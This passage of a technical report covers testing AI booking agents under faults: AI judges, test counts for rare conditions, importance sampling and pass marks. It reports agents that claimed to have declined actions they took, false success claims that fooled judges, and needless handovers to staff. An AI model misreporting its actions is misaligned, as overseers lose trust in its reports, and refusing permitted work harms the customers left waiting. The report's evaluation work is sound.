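Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where averaging would hide rare catastrophes. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted part of that score, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.0025, which it could recover by handling reworded requests slightly better.

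### The reliability of AI judges

Fault tests can produce thousands of transcripts, and researchers usually have an AI model read and label them. The model's labels are least reliable for subtle distinctions. Kraishan checked a model's labels by labeling 100 trials by hand. On whether the agent had treated a result as a problem, the two sets of labels matched in 85.9% of the 92 trials that appeared in both (Cohen's kappa was 0.69). When the labels also separated acknowledging a problem from explaining it away, kappa fell to 0.47, and Kraishan abandoned that distinction. An approver who wants to score diagnosis would need a similar distinction.

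The choice of judge can affect a score more than the choice of agent. Soni combined fixed rules with two AI judges and took the majority label. One judge's scores for correct tool use averaged about 6 percentage points lower than the other's, whereas ten of the 19 models scored within 4 points of one another.

Judges have particular trouble detecting false success. Advani tested five judges with several prompts and measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. The best judge's score rose to 0.64 when Advani hid the agent's last message. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83.

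Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of conversations would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's, so reviewing 10% of the judge's set could have caught only about 22% of them even with a perfect judge. The judges were also older models, and newer ones may do better.

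Judges can also penalize honest answers. Sethi and colleagues found that when a question fell outside what the tool could do, their judge sometimes labeled a truthful refusal as an invented excuse. A human reviewed 10 such labels and confirmed none of them.

For refunds, the airline can avoid most of these problems by reading the ledger, which shows what the agent paid, however confident it sounded. Advani likewise recommends checking the system's actual state when the stakes are high. The airline would still need a judge, or a person, to assess what the agent told the customer. It should test that judge on human-labeled transcripts of the same faults, including some with false confirmations.

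### Agents that always stop

An agent that passes every request to staff pays no wrong refunds and breaches no rules, so it gets a perfect safety score while doing no useful work. A test in which stopping is always correct would also reward this agent.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version contains a single change, such as a failed tool or a contradictory instruction, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always stops or always acts scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

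Most of these agents did not stop often enough. On average they acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back correctly in 59.1% of those they should not have. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). GPT-5 scored 62.3% on the pairs involving a failed tool. Whenever it handled the working version correctly, it also stopped correctly in the broken one, so every pair it lost included a mistake with working tools. Those mistakes may have been needless stops or other errors, and a test with only broken tools would have missed them.

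Liu and colleagues also separate what an agent does from what it says. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they did so without saying so. In another 2.6%, or 115 runs, they took the action and then claimed to have declined. A judge that read only the final message would have passed all 115. Checking the log for the forbidden action caught 98 of them. The other 17 were requests for information, which involved no such action.

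Even a low rate of needless stops creates a lot of extra work. If the booking agent needlessly hands over 1% of the airline's 995,000 routine requests, staff receive 9,950 extra cases a year, about twice the number of off-nominal requests. Customers wait longer, and employees who see mostly false alarms may start approving cases without reading them. Stopping can also do harm directly, as when a robotaxi blocks a fire station.

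How much caution is reasonable depends on the cost of a mistake. If a handover always prevents the loss, it is worth making when

probability that acting causes a loss > cost of the handover ÷ size of the loss.

If a handover takes $6 of staff time and a second refund would cost $240, the agent should hand the case to staff whenever the chance of paying twice exceeds 2.5%. For a wrong answer about legroom that costs the airline $10 in goodwill, the threshold is 60%. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested did not adjust in this way. They refused or asked for clarification on 63.0% of tasks that would have changed something and 62.0% of tasks that only asked for information. The airline should therefore set a looser limit on needless handovers for refunds than for questions about seats.

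## How many tests are enough for rare conditions

Suppose the airline injects a timeout into 100 refund tests and the agent never pays twice. An agent that pays twice after 3% of timeouts would still pass all 100 tests about one time in 20. The number of tests the airline needs depends on the double-payment rate it wants to rule out and on how much the tests differ from one another.

### Frequency and response

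The risk from off-nominal conditions is a sum over all of them:

harmful responses per year = requests per year × Σ (fᵢ × hᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of requests in which condition i arises, and hᵢ is the share of those requests in which the agent responds harmfully, as the airline has defined harm for that condition. With the invented figures for three of the airline's conditions, the sum looks like this:

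| Condition | Occurrences per year | Harmful response rate | Harmful responses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search times out | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Payment times out | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Refund is in the wrong currency | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Total | 4,510 | | 225 |

Fault injection measures only how often the system responds harmfully to a fault, because the tester decides when the fault occurs. The fault's frequency has to come from the airline's records.

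The formula can also be used in reverse to find the highest rate of harmful responses the airline can accept. If it accepts one double charge a year from its 500 payment timeouts, the agent may respond harmfully to at most 0.2% of them. Accepting one mishandled currency error a year would allow a rate of 10%, because only ten currency errors occur each year. But each mishandled one costs $20,000, so the airline might accept only one in 100 years, which lowers the limit to 0.1%. Confirming a lower rate takes more tests, so a rare condition needs fewer tests than a common one that causes the same harm, but severe harm can greatly increase the number needed.

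### The zero-failure bound

If the agent responds harmfully at a rate h, the chance that n independent tests produce no harmful response is (1 − h)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%, the airline needs enough tests that an agent with a rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The airline therefore needs 299 tests. As a rule of thumb, n clean tests rule out rates above about 3 ÷ n. If the airline wants to allow one harmful response, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

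0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 473.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Its last column shows the matching level in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, as listed in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020). These levels apply to systems that act only occasionally, so the standard states their permitted failure rates per use instead of per hour.

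| Rate to rule out | Tests with no harmful response | Tests with one allowed | IEC 61508 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 4 |

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software, although it also states that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

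A 95% confidence level means that an agent whose true rate of harmful responses is at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Good agents can also fail. One with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would produce at least one harmful response in 299 tests about 26% of the time. With 473 tests and one harmful response allowed, it would fail about 8% of the time.

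The airline has to choose its test plan before it starts. If it runs 299 tests but extends the series to 473 after seeing one harmful response, an agent that responds harmfully 1% of the time gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The airline also has to restart the count if it changes the agent's instructions in response to a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it has not.

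The airline also needs a full set of tests for each condition. If it divides 299 tests evenly among eight conditions, each gets about 37, and 37 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 8%. All 299 tests together would support only a claim about the average failure rate across the eight conditions.

The airline cannot use the statistics to decide whether 1% is low enough. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions, and that a statistical test then be used to check whether the system stays within them. Their test fits a normal distribution to a neural network's confidence scores to estimate the probability of failures rarer than any observed. They acknowledge that the scores do not always follow that distribution. Counting harmful responses does not require this assumption,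 but it takes more tests.

### Waiting for conditions to arise

The airline could wait for its customers to encounter faults instead of injecting them. The table shows how long it would take to observe 299 cases at 1,000,000 requests a year.

| Condition | Frequency | Requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any off-nominal condition | 1 in 200 | 59,800 | 22 days |
| Payment times out | 1 in 2,000 | 598,000 | 7 months |
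| Refund is in the wrong currency | 1 in 100,000 | 29.9 million | 30 years |

About 240 of the 299 cases collected in three weeks would be search timeouts, the most common and least expensive condition. The airline would expect fewer than one currency error in that time. An agent that mishandled half of the currency errors would cost the airline about $3 million over the 30 years needed to complete the test.

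If an injected test takes two minutes, 299 of them take about ten hours. Testing rare conditions deliberately therefore lets the airline learn in a day how the agent responds to a condition that would otherwise occur ten times a year, and no customer is harmed if the agent gets it wrong.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The formulas above assume independent tests, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a scenario is easy for the agent, the agent will probably handle it correctly all 20 times, so the later runs add little evidence. Writing 24 refund scenarios and running each 20 times is therefore much less work than writing 480 scenarios, but it provides less evidence.

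Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of variation. For k tasks with m runs each,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks) ÷ k + (variance within tasks) ÷ (k × m).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Substituting it into the formula shows that the variance is larger than it would be for k × m independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

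design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 480 runs are equivalent to about 480 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 72 independent ones. If all 480 finish without a failure, the airline can rule out failure rates above about 4%, whereas 480 independent tests would rule out rates above about 0.6%. Rerunning the same 24 scenarios more times would help little, because the runs can never be equivalent to more than 24 ÷ 0.3 = 80 independent tests.

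A correlation of 0.3 may be optimistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks. The correlation between runs of the same question was 0.304 for a GPT-4o agent on the hardest questions and 0.774 for a GPT-5 agent on the easiest. At 0.774, the airline's 480 runs would provide only as much information as 31 independent runs. The GPT-5 agent was more consistent at every level of difficulty, which makes each repetition less informative. These were routine tasks, so the correlations under injected faults could differ.

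For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks is therefore better than repeating each task more times. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if tasks vary five times as much as repeated runs do, 100 tasks with 4 runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. A few repetitions still help show whether the agent handles the same fault differently from run to run.

When results vary, the tester can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks for agents, draws tasks at random with replacement, then draws runs within each task. An interval that ignored the variation between tasks was narrower. If every run was clean, resampling can't measure the uncertainty because it produces only clean results, and ρ can't be estimated either. The airline could instead use a cautious value of ρ from similar tests,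 or count each scenario once. If it counts each scenario once, 24 clean scenarios rule out only failure rates above 12%.

New scenarios help only if they differ in ways that affect the agent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred in versions with the fraction 2/7. An airline that changed the customer's name in every test but kept the refund at $240 could miss an error that occurs only with other amounts.

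### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1% or 0.1%, but the limits in aviation are far lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so a tester would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

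Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system,

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. Other evidence, such as a good design process, can strengthen the initial belief. But if the observer needs confidence in a million hours and can test for only a thousand, nearly all of that confidence has to exist before the test begins.

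In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula and related methods to driverless cars. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark and imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
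| The death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 500 years |

A larger fleet shortens these times. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 are close to the shortest distance in the table. But Waymo drove those miles on roads shared with the public, so they came too late to inform the first approval. They also span several versions of its software, so not all of them describe the current system.

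Another objection in the same discussion is that nobody approves a car on mileage alone. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the miles should be judged by how much they add to the confidence developers already have. This is a fair criticism of treating the miles in the table as a requirement, but developers still have to justify that earlier confidence.

#### Why rare conditions are easier

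Butler and Finelli identify an exception that applies well to the booking agent. Test time depends on how often the system receives an input in service and how quickly a tester can supply one. They kept the target failure probability at one in a billion for a ten-hour mission and assumed each test took a tenth of a second. Software that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while software that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years.

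An off-nominal condition resembles that slow input. The airline encounters only ten currency errors a year, but a tester can create hundreds in a day. If the agent handles 2,995 of them without harm, the airline can claim a harm rate below 0.1% per error and expect less than one harmful response in 100 years. The overall risk is low mostly because the errors are rare, not because the agent is ultra-reliable on each one.

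Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually take longer to test and that somebody has to check each result. Both problems apply to AI agents, since a test may last minutes and a person may need to read the transcript. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, but that this made doubts about the test setup and the judging of results more important. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

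#### Multiplying the rates of two safeguards

An approver can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to get a much lower combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent attempts a second charge after 1% of timeouts and the payment system fails to block 1% of duplicates. If those failures are independent, a double charge follows 1 timeout in 10,000. But a timeout that leaves no record of the first charge could cause both failures, making double charges more frequent than that.

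Butler and Finelli show how such dependence can escape notice. Suppose two programs would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who watched them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. The airline is in a better position because it can inject the timeout and count how many duplicate charges get past both safeguards. It still needs 29,956 clean tests to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

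### Searching for failures efficiently

Most tests of a good system reveal no failures. A tester who knows roughly where the failures are can test that area more heavily and then correct the results for the extra focus. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this as three steps: find the region where the system is likely to fail, target it, and certify the resulting failure probability. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, developed the method with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley.

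#### Adaptive search

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method on a simulated car that must brake behind another. The researchers started with a set of distances and speeds that a simple model classed as safe, assuming braking at 8 m/s². They then simulated the car with braking at only 3 m/s². Some starting points in the set led to collisions, and nearly all of those points were in a thin strip along its edge.

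Random tests would rarely land in that strip. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next test usually goes to the point with the lowest value of

|m − 0.5| − κσ,

where m is the prediction on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (collision), σ is the uncertainty and κ determines how much weight uncertainty gets. The search therefore favors points near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and points about which the model knows little. It also chooses some points at random in case there is a second dangerous region elsewhere.

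In work for NASA, He and Schumann (2023) applied a similar search to neural networks that steer an aircraft along a runway (*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). Each simulated run took about three minutes, so they could not waste many. They placed a patch of dirt at different points on the camera lens and mapped where it disrupted the steering. The network with the better overall performance failed when dirt covered certain critical spots, while the weaker network was less sensitive. A comparison of two networks is only anecdotal, but it is another case in which choosing by routine score would have selected the system that coped worse with a fault.

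#### Importance sampling

A targeted search, like testing by harm, distorts the raw failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

weight = probability of the case in service ÷ probability of the case in the test.

Suppose 1% of the airline's refunds after a timeout are large payments in a foreign currency, and a search suggests that the agent has trouble with them. The airline takes half of its 1,000 tests from these refunds and the other half from the ordinary mix, which also contains a few of them.

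| Kind of refund | Share in service | Tests | Weight | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, foreign currency | 1% | 505 | 0.0198 | 101 |
| All others | 99% | 495 | 2 | 0 |

The agent responded harmfully in 10.1% of the tests, but the estimated rate in service is

(101 × 0.0198 + 0 × 2) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.2%.

If the airline had drawn all 1,000 tests from the ordinary mix, it would have expected to see only about two harmful responses.

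Keeping half of the tests ordinary protects the airline if its search missed something. A single harmful response among the other refunds would double the estimate to 0.4%. Dietrich and colleagues call this mix of ordinary and targeted tests a defensive mixture. If α is the share of tests aimed at the suspected region, no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α), so one unexpected result cannot completely dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns that the estimate can collapse if the targeted tests largely miss one kind of failure.

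#### What the method gains

In the braking example, where the true failure probability was about 0.845%, the upper bound from importance sampling approached the true value much faster than the bound from ordinary sampling. The error of the importance sampling bound fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of tests, compared with 1 ÷ √N for ordinary sampling. The gain was smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a height range, where the learned region had missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with ordinary sampling, while the true value was about 1.37%.

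With a few hundred tests, the method can be worse than simple counting. Dietrich and colleagues calculate their bound as

weighted average + √(2V ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight and 1 − β is the confidence level. If 299 tests produce no harmful response, the first two terms are zero. With 95% confidence and W = 2, the last term comes to 5.8%, while 299 clean tests from the ordinary mix give a bound of 1%. The method is useful when a tester can run thousands of cheap simulations, but an airline that can afford only 299 tests of a condition should draw them from the ordinary mix and count.

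Boundary search also suits cars better than agents, because a small change in speed or distance usually makes a small difference to a car's safety. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity and fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events. The timing of a timeout may have a clear boundary, such as the moment the payment goes through, but a customer's wording can't be placed on any obvious scale.

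Kim and colleagues therefore used a method without a boundary. They sampled many versions of a problem, found which names and numbers occurred most often in failures, and tested those more heavily. For one model and problem, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to produce an equally precise estimate, but in another case it needed only about four times as many. An airline could vary the amount, currency and timing of its refund tests in the same way. But the researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, so the method offers little help when an agent has not failed at all.

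*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which pauses a model partway through its answers and uses more of the test budget to continue those that seem to be heading toward a failure. The method identifies such answers from the model's internal activity, which an airline that buys access to a model online usually cannot see.

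### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A search can reveal that an agent pays twice when a timeout coincides with a currency conversion. That is enough to start on a repair, but it does not show whether the problem will occur daily or once in a century.

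The number of failures found depends on how hard the tester looked. A tester who finds 30 failures in one agent after a week and 10 in another after a day has not shown that the first agent is worse. A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may be safe or the tester may have looked in the wrong places. Littlewood and Strigini likewise regard stress testing of software as a way to find bugs, not to measure reliability.

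The two tasks also call for different uses of the budget. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts by how likely more runs are to expose a failure, without first estimating a failure rate for each. This suits discovery, but it overrepresents difficult prompts, so an unweighted average of the results would not estimate the failure rate in service. The airline should search for failures first, repair what it finds, and then estimate the rate with new tests. Reusing the repaired cases would measure how well the agent handles problems the developer already knew about.

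### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

The final risk estimate depends on how often faults occur, so it can become wrong even if the agent has not changed and every fault-injection result is still correct. If the airline changes its payment provider and timeouts rise from 1 in 2,000 bookings to 1 in 200, an agent that charges twice after 4% of timeouts will make 200 double charges a year instead of 20.

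The mix of cases within a condition can change too. In the refund example, the estimated rate was 0.2% because large foreign refunds made up 1% of the total. If a new international route raises their share to 5%, the rate rises to 1%. If the airline has kept the results for each kind of refund, it can recalculate the weights without repeating the tests. DNV therefore treats its guarantee as conditional on the assumed operating conditions and the realism of the simulator.

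An airline can allow for some of this uncertainty with the same statistics. If it recorded ten currency errors last year, the long-run average could plausibly be as high as 17 a year. If it has never seen a condition in 1,000,000 requests, the rule of thumb puts the frequency at no more than about 3 in a million. At a million requests a year, that limit and 299 clean tests together give at most 3 × 1% = 0.03 harmful responses a year, or about one in 33 years. Since each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the airline can have at least 90% confidence in the combined limit.

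This works only for conditions that the airline has listed and would have noticed in its records. People can also change how often a condition occurs. If customers discover that canceling during a payment timeout sometimes produces two refunds, a condition that arose by accident 500 times a year could become much more common.

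## Deciding whether off-nominal behavior gets its own pass mark

An approver who has tested a system both in routine work and under faults has to decide how the two sets of results count toward approval. Supporters of a separate pass mark for off-nominal behavior give three reasons: averages obscure results from rare conditions, routine testing yields little evidence about those conditions, and convenience in routine work should not offset certain harms. The first two reasons support separate reporting and separate tests, but only the third supports a separate pass mark.

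### What the three arguments support

Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that, under any weighted average, one system can score higher overall than another but be worse on the most critical dimension. Suppose behavior under faults has a quarter of the weight. A system that scores 0 under faults and 1 on everything else gets 0.75 overall, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on everything. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, not that the wrong system wins in any particular comparison. An approver could also avoid the problem by reading the routine and fault scores side by side, without setting a pass mark for either.

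The claim about evidence is also correct. A random sample of 299 requests from the airline's ordinary traffic would contain one or two off-nominal ones on average, and has a 22% chance of containing none. The airline therefore has to create faults deliberately to learn how an agent handles them. But it could still combine the results with those from routine requests in a single score.

The remaining argument is about harms. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died each year before the system, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die each year with it, 40 of them pedestrians. Many people would reject that system even though it saves 50 lives a year, because it transfers risk from people in cars to people outside them. Koopman and Widen therefore define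 acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one.

They concede that multiplying probability by severity may be adequate where money is a morally acceptable remedy. If the booking agent issues a second refund, it costs the airline $240, and the airline is entitled to weigh that against what it saves on other requests. But neither the customer with chest pain nor the child who travels without supervision gains anything from a stranger's faster booking. So the moral argument for a pass mark is strong for those two conditions and weak for most of the refund faults.

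### When System B is better than System A

The two agents from the start of the report show what is at stake when harms can be traded. System A mishandles 2,500 more off-nominal requests a year than System B, and System B mishandles 9,950 more routine ones. System B is therefore better if an off-nominal mistake costs more than

9,950 ÷ 2,500 = 3.98

times as much as a routine mistake. The table counts each routine mistake as one unit of harm.

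| Harm of an off-nominal mistake | System A, total harm | System B, total harm | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,900 | 30,350 | A |
| 3 | 28,900 | 31,350 | A |
| 5 | 34,900 | 32,350 | B |
| 20 | 79,900 | 39,850 | B |

The factor of four is an average over very different conditions. Suppose a routine mistake costs the airline $10 in goodwill. If System A's 2,500 extra failures are all flight searches that timed out, at $5 each, they cost $12,500, while System B's extra routine mistakes cost $99,500, so System A is better. If five of the 2,500 are instead refunds in the wrong currency, at $20,000 each, and the rest are still timeouts, System A's extra failures cost about $112,000 and System B is better. The airline therefore needs the results for each condition, not just the two off-nominal scores, to choose between the systems.

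### A single score weighted by harm

The calculation above is the most serious objection to a separate pass mark, because System B came out ahead whenever off-nominal mistakes were harmful enough, even without a second track. Vehicle engineers already assess risk this way. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes estimating a vehicle's risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash in it and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the products across the operating domain.

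With a pass mark of 80%, a system that handles 81% of faults gets the same result as one that handles 99%, while one that handles 79% fails. A harm-weighted score reflects every improvement, and it can also show that a system's routine mistakes are the larger problem. If everyone knows and accepts the frequencies and the weights, the objection succeeds, because the score already contains everything relevant to the decision and adding a pass mark can only make the result worse.

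Changing the kind of average does not help much when the weights are wrong. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness index for AI agents that uses a geometric mean, which a low score pulls down further than it would an ordinary average. With equal weights, System A's 98% and 40% give √(0.98 × 0.40) = 0.63, against 0.93 for System B. But if the airline weights the two scores by how often each kind of request occurs, System A gets 0.976 and System B 0.970, so System A again scores higher. Bousetouane, whose company makes the software that calculates the index, acknowledges that the geometric mean reduces how much high scores can offset low ones but does not eliminate the effect. The index therefore also has hard blocks, such as a critical safety failure, that cap the total below the level needed for release.

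In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) found that a weighted score matched a set of separate gates on injected faults only when its weights and threshold were well chosen. Neither rule caught faults that no detector covered.

### Uncertain frequencies and disputed weights

An approver seldom knows the frequencies well. System B's advantage depends on how common off-nominal requests are:

| Share of requests that are off-nominal | System B is better if an off-nominal mistake costs more than |
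|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 routine mistakes |
| 1 in 200 | 4 routine mistakes |
| 1 in 50 | 1 routine mistake |

Suppose the airline counts one mishandled fault as equal to ten routine mistakes. System A scores better if faults occur in 1 in 1,000 requests, and System B scores better if they occur in 1 in 200, so a new payment provider with less reliable software could reverse the decision a month after the airline made it. A pass mark of 80% for off-nominal requests gives the same result at either frequency, provided the mix of conditions stays the same, because it applies to the share of faults the agent handles. The yearly harm still changes with the frequency, but the pass mark helps the airline avoid choosing an agent that would do badly if faults became more common.

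People also disagree about how much weight to give different harms. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites experiments in which people demanded substantially greater safety from automated drivers than from human ones. A manufacturer that counts all crash deaths equally will therefore reach a different total than the public. Vehicle regulations have not resolved this. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the European Union's 2022 rules and an earlier UN regulation use human driving as the baseline but do not make clear how to treat harms that net accident statistics omit.

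Whoever sets the weights can also decide which system is approved. In the comparison of Systems A and B, a developer could get System A approved just by arguing that an off-nominal mistake is three times as bad as a routine one, rather than five times, and both figures sound reasonable.

A pass mark requires a value judgment too. Levy and Perl compare an acceptable failure rate to a speed limit, where society tolerates some accidents in return for mobility. They want an authority to publish the rate before testing begins so that the people affected can contest it, and they admit that a badly chosen limit would produce certificates that mean little. An authority could publish harm weights in advance just as easily. People can use evidence about timeouts to debate how often an agent may pay twice after one. To set a harm weight, though, they have to agree on how many slow replies are as bad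 as one missed medical emergency, and many would refuse to name a number.

### What a strict pass mark loses

A pass mark can keep out a system that would reduce harm. Suppose the airline's staff mishandle 4% of routine requests and 25% of off-nominal ones, while a new agent mishandles 2% and 22%. If the agent must handle 80% of off-nominal requests correctly to pass, it fails with 78%, and the airline keeps its staff. The airline then makes 19,900 more routine mistakes and 150 more off-nominal ones each year than it would have made with the agent.

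The stakes are higher for driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compared two policies for the United States. One allowed sales from 2020, when the cars would be 10% safer than human drivers, and the other made manufacturers wait until 2040, when the cars would be nearly perfect. By 2070, the earlier release would save an estimated 1.1 million lives and the later one 580,000, assuming that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers, thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies, since a backlash after an early crash could halt the industry. The later release also required near perfection, which an off-nominal pass mark need not demand, but the projection is still a good reason to compare the pass mark with what current drivers, or booking staff, achieve.

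Separate pass marks also make the overall verdict less reliable, because one unlucky result is enough to fail the whole assessment. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly reliable by itself (coefficient above 0.75). Yet agreement between the overall verdict and the students' true competence was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because few students failed.

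The airline would meet the same problem with its eight conditions. A good agent might respond harmfully to 0.1% of faults when the limit is 1%. It would pass any one series of 299 tests with no harmful response about 74% of the time, but it would pass all eight series only 9% of the time. If each series had 473 tests and allowed one harmful response, the agent would pass all eight about 50% of the time. An airline that wants many pass marks has to run more tests or accept rejecting good agents.

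Retakes cause the opposite error. Möltner and colleagues calculated that if students could repeat each exam twice without learning anything new, about half of the students who were not competent would pass. An agent with a harmful response rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing one series of 299 tests, and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The airline should limit how often developers can resubmit a barely changed agent.

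### A limit first, then a score

An approver can combine the two methods, as Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, does in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE treats a risk above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. For the risk of death, it suggests limits of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. Below the limit, people may accept a risk in return for benefits, as long as those responsible reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. If a risk is small enough, HSE would not usually ask for further measures to reduce it.

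HSE arrived at this scheme because each method has a weakness when used alone. Fixed limits can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst cases and to require safety measures that cost far more than they are worth. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear.

Lonkar turns the same idea into a rule for software. A system is eligible if

overall score ≥ minimum, and upper confidence limit on the error rate ≤ permitted rate, for every critical item.

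The approver uses the score to rank only the systems that satisfy every limit. The rule uses the upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate, so a developer cannot pass by running very few tests. Lonkar also points out that eight 95% limits do not give 95% confidence in all eight at once. To get that, the airline can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the conditions, which raises the requirement from 299 clean tests per condition to 505.

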